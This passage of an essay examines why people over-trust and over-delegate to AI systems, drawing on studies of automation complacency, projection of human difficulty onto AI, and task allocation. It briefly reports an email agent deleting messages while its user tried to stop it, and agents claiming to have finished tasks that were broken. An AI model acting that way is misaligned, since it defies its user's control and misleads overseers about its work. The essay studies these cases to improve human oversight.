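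Even specialists make the mistake of trusting an AI system with a larger task because it handled a smaller one. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, an essay that collects examples of carelessness with AI, describes how Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent to her real email. It began deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer. She wrote afterwards that the same setup had worked for weeks on a toy inbox.

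Staff can also make a system's record look better than it should by correcting its mistakes without reporting them. An employee who spots a wrong total in a draft invoice will usually fix it and send the invoice, and the company counts a success for the system. If staff fix half of the system's mistakes this way, the company records a true error rate of 10% as 5%. It also leaves the time they spend on corrections out of the system's cost, so it underestimates both e and c_a.

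Few organizations log such repairs, and a count of finished tasks would not include them, so direct evidence is scarce. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said agents often claimed to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction. One developer reported spending more time "explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

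In Anthropic's session data, results varied with the user's expertise. Sessions reached "verified success", which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task. For users at an intermediate level or above, the rate was 28% to 33%. This comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month. In sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached verified success.

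Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so users whose sessions went well may have looked more expert, and this may explain some of the gap. Even so, a company that runs a pilot with its best staff and then gives the system to everyone should expect worse results. If it lets those staff go because of the pilot's success, it also loses the knowledge that made the pilot succeed.

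### Less checking after a run of successes

People check a system less closely after it has worked well for a while. They then find fewer errors, so its record improves even though the system hasn't changed.

Psychologists studied this tendency in pilots and other operators long before language models existed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that people monitor automated systems poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This problem, called automation complacency, affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. A related problem, automation bias, leads people to follow a wrong recommendation or miss something the system failed to point out. It affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions don't prevent it.

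Before changing the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one permission request for a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted.

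Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they were not working on their own code. Real users may well catch more than 13.6%. The fall within a session is more informative here, and it happened over only 50 requests.

Now suppose that a system handles 2,000 cases a month and errs on 5% of them, and that its reviewer's attention declines as the testers' did:

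| | First month | Later month | Later month, if the system gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Errors made | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share the reviewer notices | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| Errors on record | 17 | 5 | 10 |
| Recorded error rate | 0.85% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Errors that get through | 83 | 95 | 190 |

The recorded error rate drops by about 70%, although the system is as unreliable as before. A manager who sees only the record might well reduce the checking further or give the system harder cases. Even if the true error rate doubled, the recorded rate would still be lower than in the first month.

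How much a manager can learn from a run of successes depends on how well the work was checked. For example, a manager might think a system's error rate is either 1% or 5%, and then see 100 cases go by without a reported error. If the reviewer catches every error, this result favors the 1% rate by 62 to 1. If the reviewer catches only one error in twenty, it favors the 1% rate by 1.2 to 1, so the manager has learned almost nothing. Complaints or audits will reveal some of the missed errors later, but possibly after the manager has given the system the larger task.

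It is often right to check a reliable system less, since checking costs money. In interviews reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), users of AI said they adjusted their checks to the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system. But several did not notice they had been careless until something visibly went wrong.

The same researchers then watched 36 people each complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a hidden defect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts. In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

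Participants caught the hidden defect in 12 of 24 attempts when the task just before it had visibly failed, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This suggests that a single success can be enough to make people relax, but the numbers are small. Overall, participants found hidden defects about as often after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%).

Evidence from ordinary work covers longer periods but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people for seven months as they reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over this period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

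Yu, Jia and colleagues think habituation explains the pattern best, but they had no measure of the code's quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. They found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is some evidence against a general improvement in the agents. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a second study of the same data, confirmed that approval rose gradually but found that reviewers' comments stayed as specific and as varied in vocabulary as before. If the reviewers had stopped paying attention, their comments would probably have become vaguer. Some reviewers may instead have learned, correctly, to trust the agents more.

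People can also become worse at checking, even when they are still trying. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a 2025 clinical study in which doctors' detection rates in colonoscopies without AI fell after AI-assisted detection was introduced. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. If AI use did cause the decline, staff who are relied on to catch a system's errors may gradually become worse at it.

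### When known faults become normal

Complacent reviewers miss errors, but people can also see a fault clearly and stop regarding it as a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. After each safe return they analyzed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and they accepted more damage over time. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed the rules. The 1986 launch took place in much colder weather than any earlier one, so the record of safe flights came from easier conditions.

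This process can lead an organization to over-delegate even when it knows a system's error rate. After people see several errors do no harm, they lower their estimate of how much harm such errors cause. But if one error in a thousand causes a disaster, a few hundred harmless ones are weak evidence that the errors are low-risk.

Some habits among users of coding agents look similar. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules allowing certain commands, and nearly all of them had rules broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

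Knowing about the dangers doesn't seem to make developers stricter. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved most kinds of action without close review more often than other developers.

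This fits Vaughan's account, but a single survey cannot show that anyone's standards have slipped over time. Some of these developers may have good reasons to think serious incidents are rare in their work, or may rely on backups and restricted access to limit damage. But only 20% of those surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have trouble finding out whether they were right.

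## How people judge an AI system's ability on tasks they have not seen it do

People often judge whether an AI system can do a new task by extrapolating from the work they have seen it do, instead of testing it on that task. Several experiments suggest that they reason about the system much as they would about a person.

### How a better model can do worse

When people see a model succeed or fail on one question, they infer how it will do on another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this the human generalization function.

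A standard test measures a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions:

accuracy on the test = Σ p(x) t(x).

Here p(x) is the share of the test that consists of question x, and t(x) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. In use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think of the model f:

accuracy in use = Σ h(x | f) t(x).

An impressive model may therefore get harder or stranger work than a modest one, including questions it can't answer.

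Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. Model B answers every question on arithmetic and multivariable calculus correctly but fails at single-variable calculus. This would be very odd in a person, because students learn single-variable calculus first. B is at least as good as A on every question. A user who sees that A can only do arithmetic uses it only for arithmetic and gets 100% accuracy. The same user sees B do well, decides that it can do math, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, B's accuracy is 67%.

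B's lower accuracy does not necessarily make it worse, since B also does more of the work. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. As in the earlier examples, a person costs $6 per question and gets 2% wrong, either model costs $0.60 per question, and each error costs $50.

| | Model A, arithmetic only | Model B, all three |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | saves $640 | saves $640 |
| Multivariable calculus | left to people | saves $640 |
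| Single-variable calculus | left to people | loses $4,360 |
| Total | saves $640 | loses $3,080 |

At these costs, the better model leaves the user much worse off. The loss comes entirely from a false belief about how well B handles single-variable calculus. A user who knew exactly what B could do would leave those questions to people and save $1,280, twice as much as with A. If an error cost less than about $11, B would come out ahead despite its failures.

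Vafa and colleagues prove that for any such pair of models, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong, some way of choosing questions makes the weaker model more accurate in use. The proof doesn't show whether people actually choose questions that way, so the researchers ran a survey.

### What one answer tells people about the next

Participants recruited through the paid-survey site Prolific estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard AI tests, on subjects such as law, literature, mathematics and logical reasoning. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments.

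When the researchers paired questions at random, seeing a model's answer to the first question did not change most people's estimate of how it would do on the second. People can infer little about a model's arithmetic from its answer to a question about a sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and asked about those more often. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula that used only whether the first answer was right. People's inferences therefore follow regular patterns.

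Those patterns can mislead people. Some participants saw Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solve an economics problem about income and saving, and became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Others saw it correctly track soccer players as they swapped positions, but it then failed an almost identical puzzle.

To compare models, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to estimate what people would believe about each one, and checked the beliefs against the models' real answers. The score for one question is

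yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the estimated belief that it will be right. The researchers then rescale the average to lie between 0 and 1. The number α says how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. It corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when at least α/(1 + α) confident, so α = 1 means a threshold of 50% and α = 99 means 99%.

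| Confidence threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.379 |

Of the eight models tested, GPT-4 scored best at 50% and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, large models can give people false confidence, so that people use them too widely.

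The reversal is weaker evidence for this than it looks. At 99%, all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, on a sample of 500 question pairs and with BERT standing in for people. Right answers also hardly count when α is 99, so the score is almost exactly the average of 1 − b over the questions a model gets wrong. The scores therefore imply that people would give GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on the questions it gets wrong, and Alpaca roughly 61%. GPT-4 gets fewer questions wrong, but the rescaling removes nearly all the credit for that, so the result doesn't show that relying on GPT-4 would do more damage than relying on Alpaca.

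GPT-4's mistakes appear to have been no easier to foresee than those of a far weaker model. If that is generally true, newer models make fewer errors, but people are no better at predicting where the remaining ones will occur. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and its scores don't show how well people can predict the performance of current systems.

### Reading human difficulty into AI

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose an explanation for these inferences: people assume that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI. Among humans, difficulty is a good guide. Anyone who can solve a high-school algebra problem can almost certainly add, so success on a hard problem is strong evidence of ability, and failure on an easy one is strong evidence against it. People who apply this reasoning to an AI system are projecting human difficulty onto it. The paper writes this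 as

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection).

The first experiment used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of them, and did about as well on problems that most people failed as on problems that nearly everyone solved. The researchers asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance on individual problems, and asked another 222 to predict the performance of a randomly chosen person.

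| | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted success, random person | about 85% | about 30% |
| Predicted success, ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |

Participants expected hard problems to hinder ChatGPT less than they would a person, but still overestimated its performance on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their predictions explained only 0.2% of the variation in its actual results.

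The researchers then showed participants ChatGPT's result on one problem and asked them to reconsider their prediction for another. By the paper's estimates, a success on one of the hardest problems raised people's predictions about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. Projection implies both results. But the second problem was always hard, so the experiment didn't test the inference that matters most for over-delegation, from success on hard tasks to success on easy ones.

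Raux (2024) registered the design and predictions of an experiment in advance in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, and Dreyfuss and Raux report the results. Participants assigned each of 60 math problems to either a person or an AI, then saw whether their pick solved it. Half the problems were "blue", which people solve 78% of the time, and half were "green", which people solve 23% of the time. The AI solved 66% of each. Participants then decided who should do ten more problems of each color. The best choice was people for blue and the AI for green.

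Some participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For others it was a "black box" with no human traits, which the researchers expected to reduce projection. In the first sample, of 309 people, fewer of the black-box group chose the AI for everything, as the registration had predicted, but no more of them made the best choice. Many participants had misjudged which color was harder for people. The researchers then ran the experiment again with 117 people and told them that blue problems were at grade-school level and green ones at high-school level:

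| Final choice | "Morgan" | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both colors | 34% | 15% |
| People for blue, AI for green (best) | 55% | 73% |

After 60 rounds of immediate feedback, a third of the people who worked with "Morgan" still gave the AI the easy problems, even though people did better on them. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that projection makes adoption all-or-nothing. Someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity sees the AI beat people at hard problems, concludes that it is more able than people, and infers that it must beat them at easy problems too. They prove that a person with λ = 1 never settles on using the AI for only one of two tasks, even when that would be best.

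The experiment supports this only in part. The mistake made little difference to the results, since using the AI for both colors would give an expected 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice. The second sample was also small. And by the end of the 60 rounds, participants in the "Morgan" group put the AI's success rate at 71% on blue problems and 70% on green ones, so on average they had learned that problems harder for people were not harder for the AI. But they put people's success rate on blue problems at 72%, when it was 78%. The AI and people must have looked about equally good at the easy blue problems to many of them, and underrating people may explain as much of the over-delegation as projection does.

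The example also no longer holds for newer models. GPT-4 solved roughly 95% of the same 414 problems, so a user who trusted it with the easy ones would have been right. The experiments are evidence about how people reason, and where that reasoning fails will vary by model.

How hard a task is for people is some guide to whether an AI system can do it. In METR's data, agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. But results vary so much among tasks of similar length that a manager who relies on human difficulty may be about right on average but badly wrong about a particular task.

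People may also misjudge the savings from using AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared one group's predictions of the time and effort simple tasks would take, with and without AI, to what other people actually needed. Participants overestimated how much AI would help. A manager who makes the same mistake will underestimate c_a, the cost of using the system, and overestimate the break-even error rate.

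### Expecting an AI system to choose as a person would

Many tasks that organizations delegate have no single right answer. For example, whether to grant a doubtful refund depends partly on how much the company values goodwill. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make choices about risk, delayed rewards, sharing and strategic games, and then to predict what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. People also tended to predict that GPT-4o would make the same choices they had. Two managers who disagree about refunds may therefore each expect the same system to decide as they would.

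He et al. use a simple model to show that such beliefs can cause over-delegation, and that improving the system can make the problem worse. In the model, the loss from delegating grows with the square of the gap between the system's choice and the one the user wants, so a user who perceives only half of the gap expects only a quarter of the loss. Suppose this user can handle a case personally for $1.20. If delegating really loses $6 a case, the user expects to lose $1.50 and rightly keeps the work. If the developer then improves the system so that the real loss is $4, the user expects to lose only $1 and delegates, and each case costs $2.80 more than before. In the calculus example too, the improvement is real but too small to justify the extra trust.

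### Carrying a belief over to the next task

When a system does many jobs through one chat window, people may take another shortcut and form a single opinion of it. Biswas and colleagues tested this with 240 people in the United States and a simulated assistant that did three tasks. The researchers scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order, making 7,200 decisions in all. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

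Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher than others' at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. If one manager finishes a first project thinking a system is 90% accurate and another finishes thinking it is 50% accurate, their estimates should differ by about 12 to 17 points at the start of a second, unrelated project.

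Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating any carry-over of judgments between unrelated tasks as irrational. The same system did all three tasks, and if systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others, a strong performance on the first is some evidence that it will do well on the second. How much carry-over is justified depends on how strongly the abilities are correlated, which participants had no way of knowing.

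Some of the measured carry-over may also reflect temperament. People who generally trust automation rated the assistant higher from the start, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point trust scale, and would tend to rate it higher on every task. But temperament can't explain all of the carry-over. The tasks came in random order, and when the researchers left beliefs out of the analysis, the assistant's actual accuracy on one task predicted people's initial ratings of it on the next.

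### Slow updating

People in the same experiment corrected their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have, so a wrong starting belief can continue to do harm.

The standard for comparison is Bayes' rule, the mathematical rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. One can represent a belief about accuracy as a number of imagined past cases. Someone who thinks a system is 80% accurate, and holds that view about as firmly as if they had watched ten cases, has in effect seen eight successes and two failures. If the next answer is wrong, the record becomes eight successes in eleven, or 72.7%. In general,

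change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n + 1),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n is the number of cases behind the current belief. Here the change is (0 − 0.8)/11, a drop of 7.3 points. A person who updates at half the Bayesian rate drops only 3.6 points, to 76.4%. If the system gets six of its first ten answers right, the Bayesian estimate falls from 80% to 70%, while this person is still at about 75%.

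Biswas and colleagues estimate that participants updated their beliefs 47% to 52% as much as Bayesian reasoning would predict. They based each participant's predicted update on a question asked at the start of a task about how one right or one wrong answer would change that person's belief. Participants therefore updated about half as much as their own earlier answers implied. Answers to such hypothetical questions are noisy, and that noise makes people appear to update less than they do, so the true figure could be somewhat higher than half.

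Carry-over and slow updating are worse in combination. In the earlier example, an error costs $50 and the break-even error rate is 12.8%. A manager impressed by the system's other work expects an error rate of 5%, as firmly as if that estimate came from 20 cases. The true rate is 20%, so delegation loses an average of $3.60 a case. If errors arrive at the average rate and the manager sees every one, a Bayesian estimate passes 12.8% after 22 cases. If the manager adjusts the estimate by only half as much after each case, it takes about 68 cases, and the extra 46 or so lose about $165.

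That calculation is optimistic because participants in the experiment saw the correct answer after every round. Managers rarely do, and they can't learn from errors their reviewers miss.

### How the same habits lead to under-use

Each of these habits can also lead people to underestimate an AI system. A manager who starts out too pessimistic will be slow to revise that view, and a bad first experience will lower expectations for tasks the system does well. Biswas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms.

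People also tend to react more strongly to errors than to successes. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, the average chance that someone would change their mind, as predicted by the BERT model, was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This difference may be reasonable. The person in the example above, who expects 80% accuracy, should lower that belief by 7.3 points after an error but raise it by only 1.8 after a success, because they already expected a success.

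People's sensitivity to the type of error is harder to defend. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and prospective parents five real exchanges with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting site ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of human-checked answers, so when it fails, it gives a good answer to the wrong question. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. For half of the participants, the useless answers were understandable misreadings, such as advice on where to install a car seat in reply to a question about which one to buy. The other half saw strange misreadings, such as a discussion of baby food brands in reply to the same question. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless.

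People whose first bad answer from the chatbot Dewey was strange then rated its accuracy about 14 points lower than people whose first bad answer was understandable. At the end, 39% of the first group asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the second, and 1.3% used it in the following three weeks, compared with 3.3%. Raters found most of Dewey's answers very useful, so some of these people turned down a good tool because its mistakes were unlike a person's. Strange mistakes may even be safer, because someone who asks about car seats is unlikely to act on advice about baby food but could be fooled by a plausible misreading of the question.

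*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), a newer experiment, found a weaker effect. It varied whether an AI tool made its errors on easy or hard tasks. This changed how well people expected the tool to perform, but not how much they were willing to pay for it. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was concentrated among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

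People's judgments of an AI system's ability also depend on the kind of task. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that people in many professions overestimate what AI can do, but it also cites 2019 studies of consumers, with over 1,400 people in the lab and over 56,000 in the field. These consumers discounted an algorithm's advice on tasks that seemed subjective, even where algorithms often outperformed people.

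The same organization can underuse an AI system at first and overuse it later. In the model of Dreyfuss and Raux, a firm that assumes AI finds the same tasks hard as people do won't adopt a system that beats people only at hard tasks, because its failures on easy ones make it look incompetent. Once the technology improves enough that the system looks more able than people overall, the firm uses it for everything, including the easy tasks that people still do better. The firm would have had good reason to regret its earlier caution, which might make it less careful about the next step.

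### Whether executives make the same mistakes

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public working online for a few dollars. Executives and procurement teams have more time to decide and more money at stake. They can consult specialists, ask a vendor's other customers, and run a trial. They also know more about AI than many of the participants did. Only 24% of the people who predicted ChatGPT's math results in 2023 had ever used AI.

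However, experience with AI may not make people much better at judging its ability. A study by He and colleagues found no evidence that people who had used generative AI more were better at predicting GPT-4o's choices, or less likely to assume it would choose as they did. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who scored higher on AI literacy started with higher expectations of the assistant, which was right only 60% of the time on average. Higher stakes may not help much either. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment in which very large payments did little to reduce people's errors in updating beliefs. The exploratory result about people who rarely follow AI suggests otherwise, so the evidence is mixed. None of it comes from people buying software for a company.

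Executives also see different evidence from the people who use a system every day. Vendors naturally demonstrate something impressive, and to anyone who assumes that tasks hard for people are also hard for AI, success on a hard task suggests that the system can be trusted with easy ones. The staff who see the system fail at simple requests may work several levels below the executives. Their complaints can sound trivial next to the demonstration, or like an attempt to protect their jobs.

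The executive's impression matters less if the company tests the system on the new task. But a test takes time and money, and someone who already feels sure has little reason to run one.

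## How well people choose which tasks to delegate

To choose well, people have to know both their own error rate on a task and the system's. On the earlier task, where an error costs $5,000, the system's break-even error rate was about 2.1% because the worker erred on 2% of cases. If the worker errs on 10% without knowing it, the break-even rate is actually about 10.1%, and refusing a system with a 5% error rate wastes about $255 a case.

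### Knowing which cases one would get right

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, had people and an AI image classifier label the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. Each photograph came with ten possible labels, one of them correct. The classifier gave each label a score, roughly the estimated chance that the label was correct. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and earned five cents per correct answer.

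Some participants worked alone. Others could press a button to pass an image to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but not its answer for that image. In a third arrangement, the AI passed an image to a person whenever its highest score for any label was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
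| People, who could pass images to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI, which could pass images to people | 87.0% |

People scored slightly higher when they could delegate images to the AI, but the gain was not statistically significant, and they would have scored 77% by delegating every image. Letting the AI delegate images to people raised its score by ten percentage points. The researchers calculated these combined scores afterwards, using answers from people who had classified all 100 images. Only three of the 146 people would have lowered the AI's score.

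A perfect division of the images between person and AI would have scored 89.9%. Together with the other figures, this implies that an average participant and the AI both got about 59 of the 100 images right. The AI alone was right on another 18, the person alone on 13, and neither on 10. People could have gained 18 points by passing on the images that only the AI got right, but they gained about two.

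The researchers attribute the failure to a lack of metaknowledge, here meaning the ability to tell which cases one would get right oneself. In a second experiment with 453 people, they tested two other explanations, that people did not know a good rule for delegating or did not want to use the AI. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group was taught to keep an image only when completely certain (a rating of 4). For another group, the software applied this rule automatically.

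| Group | Images passed to the AI | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

People who learned the rule followed it willingly and delegated more than twice as often. But even when the rule was enforced, accuracy was about the same as the AI's alone, because people were certain about many images they got wrong. Their certainty varied with difficulty on images that at least 70% of people could classify, but on the 41 harder images it had almost no relation to how often they were right.

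People's certainty was a useful guide overall. In the group using its own judgment, people correctly classified 43% of the images they kept with a certainty rating of 1, and 87% of those they rated 4. But their certainty failed as a guide on the hard images, where assistance would have helped most.

Feedback did not help either. In a third experiment, Fügener and colleagues showed some participants the correct answer and the AI's answer after every image. These participants delegated 12.4% of images to the AI, compared with 12.0% for those without feedback. This is weak evidence, because accuracy in both groups was only about 54%, and the researchers note that the quality of work on Mechanical Turk had fallen during the pandemic. The median participant delegated one image in a hundred, even though the AI was right 77% of the time, so many participants may have been answering without trying.

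The AI could delegate well because its confidence scores were accurate: they averaged 76.9%, and it got 77 images right. The photographs also came from the same collection as its training images. When the researchers made the images blurrier, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, but passing its doubtful images to people still raised accuracy to about 63%, compared with 48% for people alone. However, a chatbot's statement that it is "90% sure" may be much less reliable than an image classifier's score.

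### Deciding before and after seeing an answer

In those experiments, people who pressed the button accepted the AI's answer before seeing it. At work, people often see the answer first and then decide whether to use it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both decisions in the same people, using a competitive trivia game. In 24 matches, 23 experienced players teamed with 16 AI agents and made 387 decisions about whether to delegate and 1,440 about whether to adopt an answer.

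Teams made delegation decisions in rounds where any player, human or AI, could interrupt a question to answer it. A correct answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost five and barred the whole team from answering that question. Teams could not check an AI's answer before the AI gave it, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game. In other rounds, the human players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer.

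Players did well when they could see the suggestions. They failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.7% of opportunities, and abandoned a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.5%. In the May preprint, whose rates differ slightly from the published ones, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and the final answers were right 81.7% of the time.

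The players' main weakness was relying too much on agreement. When their first answer was wrong and one AI gave the same answer, they missed 60.7% of their chances to adopt a correct suggestion. A matching answer can look like confirmation even when it is wrong. When the players and the AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was close to useless for picking the right answer.

Teams had more trouble deciding when to mute an AI. Gor and colleagues compared each decision with the best one in hindsight and found that teams chose the best moment only 9% of the time. They muted the AI too late in 73% of cases, often after it had already lost them points, and too early in the other 18%, by an average of about ten questions in a twenty-question game. Even so, eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs on, and teams achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect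 hindsight.

Muting late is not always a mistake, because a team has to see an AI fail a few times before it can know the AI is unreliable. A company in the same position also has to go through those early failures, and they may do more harm than the loss of five points.

These players probably did so much better than the people classifying images partly because they were experts who cared about winning and saw results quickly. People can also often tell when they don't know the answer to a trivia question, because no name comes to mind, whereas a blurry photo of a dog always looks like some breed. When players had no answer or little confidence in it, they adopted an AI's suggestion 96.3% of the time, and the suggestion was right in 73.4% of those cases.

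Busy staff at a company are unlikely to do this well, but the experiment suggests that metaknowledge depends on the task and that seeing an answer gives people something to check.

### Accepting wrong answers

Seeing an answer can also stop people from thinking. The best-known example among professionals is a 2023 experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants at Boston Consulting Group access to GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, the consultants who used it worked faster and produced better work. On a business problem chosen to be beyond its ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than consultants without it. Today's models are far more capable, so the experiment can't be used to estimate their error rates, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can fail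 to notice where a system stops being reliable.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. On each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation.

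| First experiment | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

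The 79.8% figure exaggerates the chatbot's influence because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all participants. If they had no effect when people didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points when people did. So of every 80 people counted as following a wrong answer, perhaps 27 would otherwise have been right.

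People with the chatbot also did better on average, solving about 51% of the puzzles when half of its answers were wrong, compared with 46% for people without it. If people responded the same way to a better or worse chatbot, access would raise their accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. That threshold is low because the puzzles were designed to fool people. On a task that staff get right 98% of the time, following a system this uncritically could do a lot of damage. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice.

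Paying people for correct answers and telling them after each puzzle whether they were right made them reject the chatbot's wrong answers more often, 42.3% of the time instead of 20.0%. But when the chatbot was wrong, their accuracy was still 45.5%, compared with 64.2% on a puzzle they had to solve without it. In another experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate but did not clearly make them more willing to follow the chatbot.

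AI advice may also make it harder for people to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. Someone who no longer notices being unsure can't use that doubt to recognize which cases need more care.

Feedback seems to matter most when people are judging the adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed difficult questions with a chatbot that argued for one of two answers. For some participants it had always argued for the right answer, and for others always for the wrong one. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation later trusted the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful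 chatbot persuaded participants 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

This need not conflict with the image experiments, where feedback had no effect. People can easily spot an adviser that is always wrong after four conversations, but learning which of their own confident judgments are wrong is harder and may take far more than a hundred images. Feedback could therefore teach a manager fairly quickly to drop a terrible system without teaching staff which cases to give to a decent one.

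### What people notice when agents fail

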